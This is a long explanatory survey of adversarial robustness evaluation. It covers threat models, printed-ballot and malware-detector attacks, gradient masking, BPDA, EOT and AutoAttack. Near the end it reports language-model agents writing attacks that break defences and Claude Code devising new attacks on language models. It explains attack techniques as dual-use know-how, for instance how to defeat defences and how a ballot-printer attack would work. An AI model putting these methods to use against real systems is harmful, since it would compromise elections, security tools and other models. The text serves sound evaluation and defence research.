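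Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors in the same paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM produces only one altered image from each original, a tiny fraction of the images in the box, yet that image fools most undefended models. He also argued that designers should weigh clean accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. The paper reproduces an example in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

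Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this trade-off into a formula. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A and falls for every attack. A robust model has accuracy A − z, on attacks as well as on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when the share of attacks among the inputs is

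p = z / A

For example, if A is 95% and attackers send 1% of the inputs, the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. For the two CIFAR-10 networks above, z is 11 percentage points and A is 96.3%, so attacks would have to make up about 11.4% of the inputs.

The break-even share is much lower if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but probably not if a fraudster has moved the money abroad. If an attack costs 100 times as much, the break-even share for the same two networks falls from 11.4% to about 0.13%. Raff and colleagues nevertheless think most companies don't need robust models, partly because training them is expensive and partly because changes elsewhere in the system can often stop the attack.

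The formula favours the robust model because it rests on the assumption that robustness works against whatever attackers actually send. That assumption fails for a model trained for max-norm changes if the attackers crop, rotate or rewrite their inputs.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

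Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the others used evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

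This sample covered only pages near the detector's decision boundary, so it excluded any malicious page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless. Similarly, an incident database can include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their other case studies help explain why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale activity such as repeated queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer who gets caught may not know which model was responsible. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed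 team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing pages.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) supports this picture for systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders normally can't access such a system's gradients or query it. They also can't alter its input values independently of one another, because many measurements of network traffic are linked. The paper regards simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the more practical threat.

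*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that research often gives attackers more access than they would have in practice, and that black-box attacks assume impractically many queries. But all six attack types it considered, including evasion, were relevant to some real systems. Attackers can also gain more access through a leak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) discusses an incident at the face-recognition company Clearview AI in which leaked information could have let an attacker download details of its models. An attacker with a complete copy of a model can query it without limit.

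Gradient attacks therefore seem to have been rare in practice up to about 2022, or at least rarely noticed, but this doesn't mean they would fail. Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the easiest method that works, so attackers could switch to gradient attacks if defenders blocked the simple tricks or better tools made gradient attacks easy.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

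Researchers can test whether max-norm robustness carries over to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best available and had not been broken within its max-norm limit. They allowed any change that left the digit readable. Their attack left all pixels within two steps of a bright one unchanged and altered the background freely. The defence's accuracy fell to 0%, although the network from the *MNIST challenge* has kept 88% accuracy under the strongest listed attack at a max-norm limit of 0.3.

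An even simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no parameters and no training data, and it caused its first error after a median of six queries. A larger max-norm budget would not cover such attacks, because a box big enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include images of other digits.

Rotations and shifts also take images far outside the max-norm bound. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that leading classifiers were vulnerable to both. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data helped relatively little. Training on the rotations and shifts that the model handled worst, and combining its predictions for several versions of an image, improved robustness considerably more.

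They also found that gradient-based methods do not reliably find the worst rotation or shift, though these methods work well within norm bounds. A PGD test can therefore make a model look more robust to rotations than it is. A rotation plus a horizontal and vertical shift involves only three numbers, so an evaluator can try a fine grid of combinations instead.

An attacker can also defeat a max-norm defence by changing an image's colours. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) let the attacker choose one smooth rule that maps old colours to new ones for the whole image, so all pixels of the same colour change in the same way. Because shading and outlines survive, people often fail to notice changes that would be obvious if they varied from pixel to pixel. For instance, brightening an image by 10% raises a pixel value of 0.8 by 0.08, or about 20 levels, which is more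 than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

The recolouring attack alone reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 3.0% accuracy. Combined with other attacks, it reduced an adversarially trained network to 3.6% and one trained with TRADES to 5.7%. The combined attacks could also make small changes to individual pixels, so the results for defended networks don't show how much damage recolouring does by itself. They do show that a max-norm defence can give almost no protection when the attacker has other ways to change the image. Laidlaw and Feizi also found that converting images to greyscale before classification, which would block changes of hue, lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

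More recent work has tested each model against many kinds of change. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) examined leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several norms and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between their average and worst-case robustness. It also summarises a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst combination for a model, accuracy fell below random guessing. That result depends on the highest strengths tested, since a large enough change defeats any classifier, but it suggests that averages over many attacks can hide severe weaknesses.

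Adversarial training carries over better to random noise. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets and measured how often each model kept the right answer under random changes. Adversarial training usually improved this more than methods designed for the purpose. This is useful when the concern is a noisy sensor rather than an attacker. However, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which tests models on 23 kinds of artificial change, cites earlier evidence that robustness to common artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data.

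### Printed ballots

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, compared the same attacks before and after printing. They trained four classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. Their attacker secretly controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the classifier later reads them as votes. The attacker also knows the classifier's parameters, which the researchers consider realistic because voting equipment in the United States has to meet standards of openness.

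The noise comes close to the indistinguishable changes for which Gilmer and colleagues found no example, but it fits the non-suspicious category better. The voter never sees the bubble without the noise, so the noise only has to look like ordinary printing. Six election security experts inspected printed samples, and the researchers used the noise levels that the experts most often judged unnoticeable. For the max norm, this level was 16/255.

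Kamal and colleagues calculate how many ballots such an attacker would have to alter. Suppose candidate B leads candidate A by 50% to 48%, and 2% of voters leave the race blank. The attacker adds noise to A's bubble.

- If the voter chooses B, the classifier sees two votes, and officials are assumed to discard the ballot.
- If the voter leaves the race blank, the classifier counts a vote for A.
- If the voter chooses A, nothing changes.

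On average, each altered ballot reduces B's lead by 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52 votes, so altering 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%, of the ballots would cancel the lead. With 100,000 voters, the attacker would have to alter about 4.8% of the ballots for a 95% chance of victory, according to the paper's formula. These figures assume that the noise always fools the classifier. If it worked only half the time, the attacker would have to alter about twice as many ballots to cancel the lead.

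The researchers therefore tested whether the noise survives printing. For each test they printed 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles, scanned them, and cleaned up the scans with a separate network before classification. The table gives accuracy under two of their six attacks. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in an image, so a bound on it allows a few large changes or many small ones.

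| Classifier | Max norm, digital | Max norm, printed | L1 norm, digital | L1 norm, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT (vision transformer) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

The max-norm attack fooled VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on every digital image but on no printed ones. ResNet-20 had at least 97.1% accuracy under each of the six printed attacks, about the same as its 97.6% on printed bubbles without an attack. VGG-16 was still vulnerable to the printed L1 attack.

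The digital test also misranked the classifiers. CaiT and the linear classifier looked more robust than the other two before printing but were less robust afterwards. An accuracy of 50% may understate the threat. Half the bubbles were blank, and Kamal and colleagues note that a model often misreads all the blank bubbles at some noise level while still reading all the filled ones correctly. In that case the attack on the election would succeed every time.

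The researchers in this study calculated the noise for digital images and then printed it, without designing the attacks to survive printing. An attacker with a similar printer and scanner could include the effects of both devices in the calculation, much as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged over random resizing. The 100% and 97.1% figures are therefore upper bounds on robustness to this attacker.

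### Malware detectors

Malware raises a different problem, because an altered program still has to run. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a detector that converts Windows programs into images, classifies them, and regularly retrains on recent samples to keep up with new malware.

They attacked the detector in two ways. White-box PGD changed the image directly, within a max-norm bound of 2/255 or 8/255, without checking whether the result corresponded to a working program. MalGuise changed the program itself and received only the detector's score. It redirects some of the program's function calls through a new section at the end of the file, which contains the original call and harmless filler instructions, so the program still does the same job. MalGuise tries different calls and fillers and keeps those that lower the score most.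 It may enlarge the file by at most 5%.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded against malware that the detector had caught before the attack. The last column gives the share of all unaltered malware that the detector caught. Each figure is an average over five months.

| Training | PGD at 8/255 succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
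| Against PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Against PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Against MalGuise, recent samples only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Against MalGuise, old and recent samples | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against PGD hardly protected the detector from MalGuise. The fall from 12.9% to 10.2% is small compared with the variation between months, and most of the other PGD-trained versions did worse than the undefended detector. Training against MalGuise didn't protect the detector from PGD either. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because PGD makes small changes all over the image, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places.

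The last column matters more for a malware author who cannot use PGD. The undefended detector misses about 30% of malware that nobody has altered to evade it, and training against PGD at 8/255 raises this to about 43%. The defence therefore gives most malware authors a better chance of avoiding detection, as Gilmer and colleagues' warning about ordinary errors would predict.

MalGuise's low success rate is partly specific to this detector. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, an older detector that reads a program's bytes directly. Li and colleagues think their image classifier tends to ignore small local changes, which gives the attack little information about what works. They also attacked only malware that all nine of their models had detected, which favours clear-cut cases. A longer search or a different method of rewriting programs might succeed more often.

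*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects against realistic attacks on text classifiers, malware detectors and detectors of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It found that these examples, which take little compute to generate, can provide protection, but only under specific conditions. Developers therefore need to test the defence against realistic attacks before relying on it.

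### Does failing a max-norm test mean failing in practice?

Carlini and colleagues defend norm-bounded tests on the ground that a model that fails one will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

The inference is sound if the attacker can deliver any image in the max-norm box to the model unchanged, can find the harmful ones, and can use them to achieve their goal. Someone who uploads prohibited pictures to a website that runs a publicly available model on the files as received meets these conditions. If PGD can defeat the model within a small budget, this attacker can use it too.

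A classifier that fails in a digital test can still be accurate when the attacked images are printed and scanned. The ballot classifier based on ResNet-20 is the clearest case, since its accuracy was 0% in the digital test and at least 97.1% in every printed one. Even an attacker who knows all the parameters needs the noise to survive the printer, the scanner and the clean-up step. Digital systems can also interfere with an attack if they resize or compress images. Carlini (2021) lists unknown image processing among the ways real systems differ from the usual research setting.

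The need to keep a program working has a similar effect. PGD fooled the malware detector with altered images, but an attacker needs an altered program that still works. The detector was still vulnerable to MalGuise, so Carlini and colleagues' prediction is correct in the literal sense that the detector lacks robustness in both settings. But a failure rate of 100% under PGD would lead to a very different decision about whether to use the detector than a rate of 13% under MalGuise.

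Limited access can also keep an attacker from finding the harmful changes inside the max-norm box. But it offers little protection against attackers who may make changes outside it, since the random lines fooled a defended MNIST network after a median of six queries.

"Almost certainly" is therefore reasonable when an attacker can submit images directly and search effectively for ones that fool the model, at budgets small enough to preserve the true label. It is too strong for systems that receive inputs through a camera or scanner, or that extract features from something that has to keep working, such as malware. A max-norm failure in those systems is a good reason to test the complete route from the attacker's object to the model's answer. The ballot and malware studies both show that this test can give a very different result from the max-norm evaluation.

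## How can an evaluation report robustness that is not there?

A measured robust accuracy overstates the true one whenever the attacks miss adversarial examples within the budget. Small overestimates are normal, but many defences have kept much of their accuracy in their developers' tests and almost none in later tests under the same threat model. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a defence deprives attacks of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

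### Three ways to lose the gradient

A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, as networks trained with FGSM sometimes do. In other cases, the defence's design makes masking unavoidable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls these cases obfuscated gradients and describes three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because its arithmetic is unstable.
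- Stochastic gradients vary with random choices that the defence makes for each input, so a gradient calculated for one choice may be misleading for the next.
- Exploding and vanishing gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times. The slopes of the rounds multiply, so 50 rounds with a slope of 0.5 each give a total slope of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is useless for an attack.

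Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shatters gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes only when the value crosses a multiple of 0.1, so the gradient is zero everywhere else. An attacker can still change the row with a small perturbation, even where the gradient is zero. Raising a value of 0.69 by slightly more than 0.01 turns the seventh digit into a one.

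### Recovering a useful gradient

If one step of a defence has no usable gradient, evaluators can run the real defence to get its output but replace that step with a similar smooth function when they calculate the gradient. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Suppose a defence rounds its single input x to one decimal place, giving r, and the margin of the correct class is 1.1 − 2r. At x = 0.52, r is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1, so the label is correct. Small changes to x don't affect r, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. With BPDA, the attacker treats r as equal to x, but only when calculating the gradient. The slope is then −2, so the attacker raises x to reduce the margin. After four steps of 0.01, x is 0.56, which the real defence rounds to 0.6. The margin is now −0.1, so the label is wrong.

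The gradient that BPDA takes from the smooth function is only approximately right, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Using the smooth function in the forward pass as well usually works much worse, because the attack is then computed against a different model.

For randomised defences, evaluators average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose a defence shifts each image left or right at random, and raising one pixel value increases the loss by 3 after a left shift but reduces the loss by 1 after a right shift. An attacker who samples only a right shift would lower the pixel value, even though raising it increases the loss by 1 on average.

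Some defences run each image through a long chain of calculations that replaces it with a more typical one. An attacker can avoid the chain by searching only among images that the chain would leave unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested these methods on defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Nine of the 13 defence papers accepted that year claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of these nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

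| Defence | Images and norm | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, max norm | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, max norm | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, max norm | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, max norm | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as image quilting | ImageNet, Euclidean norm | over 60% | 0% |

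The max-norm budget was 0.031 throughout. Every attack stayed within the threat model that the defence's developers had chosen.

The second row shows how masking can make a good defence worse. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so the encoding lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The developers had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, and the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

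PixelDefend uses an image-generating model to move each input towards a more probable image before classification. Its developers had dismissed attacks on the complete system because the gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. BPDA avoided both problems.

The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under attack. It replaces each digit with a similar one from a generative model. The researchers found adversarial digits that the model could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unaltered. The actual defence copied them imperfectly, so the attack often failed.

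Two of the nine defences, adversarial training as proposed by Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, did not rely on obfuscated gradients. The robustness claims made for them held up.

### Why the attacker must move last

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and restricted only by the threat model. Building the attack after the defence matters because researchers developed and tuned existing attacks on earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues warn that even the best of these attacks may work badly against a new defence.

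*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) illustrates the problem. Xu, Evans and Qi made adversarial images against the undefended network, then smoothed them by replacing each pixel value with the median of a two-by-two window before classifying them. Under an untargeted max-norm attack on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised accuracy from 0% to 66.1%.

Xu and colleagues state that they did not consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. They also note that smoothing works so well against this attack partly because the attack's changes are very small. An attacker who expected smoothing could include it in the gradient calculation or make larger changes. The 66.1% therefore measures only how well smoothing counters adversarial images made for a model without smoothing.

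Every later change to a defence requires a new adaptive attack. SABRE, a defence published at a leading security conference in 2024, went through four versions in about a month. Its developers had reported that attacks at 8/255 succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) broke each version with a tiny change to the code.

| Version | What stopped the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
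|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test code used BPDA where the true gradient was available and better | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| 2 | A new rounding step had a slope that pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
| 3 | Another rounding step made the gradient zero | Left out the step during the attack | 0% |
| 4 | PGD's steps led away from adversarial examples, for reasons Carlini did not pursue | Reversed the steps | 4% |

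(For version 2, Carlini had to train the network himself because the developers had not released one.)

The first version shows that a method for overcoming gradient masking can itself cause masking if an evaluator uses the method in the wrong place. The developers told Carlini that they meant SABRE to resist only the attacks in their paper. Such a defence offers little security, since an attacker can change one line of code.

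### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To see whether evaluations had become reliable, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what was originally claimed. They offered their code or adversarial images to all the developers, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

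One of the 13 defences borrows error-correcting codes from telecommunications. It gives each class a codeword of ones and zeros and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The answer is the class whose codeword is closest to the combined output. Suppose cats have the codeword 00000, dogs 11100 and ships 00111. If an attacker flips the first digit for a picture of a cat, the output is 10000. This is still closest to the codeword for cats, so the attacker has to fool at least one more network.

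The developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 0.031. They also plotted accuracy against budget and took the steep fall as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because the plotted accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy.

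They found the cause in the code. Each network ended with a sigmoid, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm, converted the results into probabilities, and took another logarithm to calculate the loss. This sequence is numerically unstable. For instance, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sigmoid of 20 to exactly 1, and the slope calculated from that value is 0.

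Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced the loss with Carlini and Wagner's, which uses the scores directly. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then made three routine improvements:

- They aimed at each of the nine wrong labels in turn.
- They ran each of these attacks from five random starting points.
- They counted an image as broken if any step of PGD fooled the defence, even if the last step did not.

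Accuracy fell below 5%, and every technique they used was already well known.

Their other attacks were also simpler than those the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without working out what their own defence required. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor indicator of whether an attack succeeded, so even an input that maximised it might not have been misclassified.

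One defence, for example, tried to detect adversarial images by adding random noise and checking how the network's scores changed. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD images stood out because the network was unusually confident about them, and images made with the smallest possible change stood out because they lay so close to the decision boundary that noise often changed the label.

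Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by picking an unaltered image from another class and searching for a change to the input that made the network produce nearly the same scores as it did for that image. Once they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the network every time and the detector caught none of the images. The defence's developers had combined EOT with PGD, which dealt with the randomness but still produced images that the network classified too confidently.

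### Results that reveal a failed attack

Published figures sometimes show that an attack has gone wrong, because properly working attacks could not have produced them. In several of these warning signs, a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, which researchers sometimes call hardness inversion.

A multi-step attack should never do worse than a single-step one, because it could take the same first step and then continue. If single-step FGSM fools a model more often than multi-step PGD, PGD has probably become stuck. SABRE's developers reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under FGSM. An attack should also never raise accuracy, because the attacker could leave the input unchanged. Yet on a set of spoken commands, the developers reported 95.68% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 83.57% without an attack.

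Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, since an attacker with the parameters can run any black-box attack too. In the thermometer paper, however, adversarial images made on a different network reduced the defence's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%. The paper's own results therefore showed that the true robust accuracy was at most 67%.

If accuracy keeps falling as the attack runs for longer, the evaluator has stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but some have needed a million. Black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries. One of the 13 defences in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues was originally tested with only ten steps. It appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, but Tramèr and colleagues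 thought it unlikely that it really was.

A larger budget should never make attacks less successful, because any change of up to 4/255 is also a change of up to 8/255. The grey-image argument can therefore be used to check results at any budget of 0.5 or more, since all such budgets allow an image to be made uniformly grey. It rules out SABRE's reported accuracy of about 92.66% at a budget of 0.5, and would also rule out a claim of 70% at 0.7. An attack with no limit should always succeed, because it can replace the image with one from another class.

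Random guessing should not find adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. Against one of the 13 defences, however, random changes with many restarts reduced accuracy on MNIST from a high level to below 50%. The defence used so much internal randomness that it misclassified even an unaltered digit on 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker could submit the same picture until the defence made a mistake.

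These signs can reveal a bad evaluation, but their absence does not show that an evaluation is sound. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning in the published results for the noise-based detector, yet they defeated it completely. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it mechanically.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings.

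Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

The two versions maximise different losses. The first uses cross-entropy, which can fail when a network's scores are very large. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 67%. Multiplying them by 100 doesn't change any label, but the probability is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient disappears. The second version therefore uses the difference of logits ratio:

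DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In this example the result is −1/2 before the multiplication and −100/200 afterwards, so changing the scale does not change the result. The attack uses a variant of this formula to target nine wrong labels in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, the Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

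Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It found a lower accuracy than the paper had reported for all but one model, where the difference was only 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks from four research groups, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. Carmon and colleagues trained theirs on additional data, and Xiao and colleagues' network uses a defence called k-winners-take-all.

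| Accuracy under | Carmon and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | Atzmon and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.69% | 92.82% | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 61.74% | 69.62% | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 59.54% | 29.73% | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 60.12% | 29.10% | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% | 66.77% | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 59.53% | 26.93% | 40.22% | 18.50% |
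| Attacks in the original paper | 62.5% | 66.9% | 43.17% | 52.4% |

The attacks give fairly similar results on the first network but widely different results on the others. Cross-entropy is almost useless against the third because the large scores make nearly every gradient entry zero, and FAB has no effect on the fourth. An evaluator who relied on either attack could have reported almost 80% accuracy.

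### Why passing AutoAttack is not enough

AutoAttack is an attack algorithm that runs the same searches on every defence, and the threat model allows other attacks. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimal test. Carlini quotes their view that it complements adaptive attacks, and criticises SABRE's developers for claiming robustness to adaptive attacks on the grounds that AutoAttack had done no better than PGD. An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defence.

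The fourth network in the table shows how much AutoAttack can miss. It uses k-winners-take-all, in which each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values a layer keeps, so the loss consists of small plateaus separated by sudden jumps. The gradient describes only the current plateau. The Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did better than the white-box attacks despite having less access to the network, which suggests that the white-box attacks had failed.

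Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained version of the same defence by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step, which smooths out the plateaus. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. The two teams cite slightly different original claims (50.0% and 52.4%), so they may not have tested exactly the same network, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

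Randomised defences also require changes to the attack. For some of them, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step. They found FAB unsuitable for randomised models because the images it produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack was still lower than originally reported for all nine randomised models they tested, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

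Talluri summarises more recent problems. Guo and colleagues designed an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and pulls the search in a poor direction. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that even the TRADES variant of adversarial training can mask gradients under some training settings.

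In the same year, Kassis and colleagues re-examined diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to remove adversarial changes. Earlier evaluations had calculated the gradients incorrectly and tested too few random draws. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over several purified copies.

### Can adaptive evaluation be automated?

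Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences they examined. This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed suite of attacks, but a weaker one against using software that can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

Spotting warning signs is the easier part. In 2024, Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist by Carlini and colleagues and pictures of pages from the SABRE paper. GPT-4 identified the impossible result at a budget of 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack, both of which the conference's reviewers had let through.

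Talluri's 2026 testing framework, AUTO-ART, checks for gradient masking before it runs attacks that need more compute. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask their gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many cases the check missed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a result. AUTO-ART also includes a quick robustness score that ranks models much as AutoAttack does, but this agreement cannot show that the score detects weaknesses that AutoAttack misses.

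Designing the attack is harder. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could do it without human help. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code, a max-norm budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark fixes the threat model but lets the agent use any attack method.

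The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but 37% of the research implementations. The best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research implementations. These scores date from 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since.

In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues recorded where the agents got stuck. The best agent at that time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked through four stages on the 51 research implementations:

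| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Gradient masking caused many of the failures. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with one it had invented, which added up the pixel values and gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD's steps did not lead towards adversarial examples, the agent never found the right remedy. Other failures had nothing to do with robustness. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain.

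An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore poor evidence that the defence works. Its successes may also overstate its ability, because other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, and the models may have seen them in training. Seeing them probably didn't help much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results.

Agents have also begun to improve the attack algorithms themselves. *AI Agent Research* (Crosley, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code repeatedly wrote, tested and revised attacks on language models. Some of these attacks outperformed all the existing methods in the comparison.

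## How should a robustness claim state its threat model?

Researchers should first describe the attacker, because that description determines what would refute the claim. They should report their tests separately to show how hard they have tried to refute it.

### A form for the claim

The tables below fill in such a form for the CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which led RobustBench's max-norm ranking in April 2026.

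| Threat model | Example |
|---|---|
| Task, data and model | Classify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label |
| Permitted changes | Max norm of up to 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| When the attacker acts | After training, by altering inputs only |
| Knowledge and secrets | The attacker knows the parameters and the defence, and nothing is secret |
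| Query limit | None |

| Evaluation | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacks and settings | AutoAttack: two versions of Auto-PGD with 100 steps each, FAB, and the Square Attack with 5,000 queries |
| Counting rule | An image counts as correct only if it survives every attack |
| Clean accuracy | 93.68% |
| Measured robust accuracy | 73.71% |
| Proved robust accuracy | None listed |

Papers often don't state when the attacker acts because it seems obvious. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker without limits could flip bits in the network's weights or plant a backdoor. Defences against adversarial examples don't address either attack.

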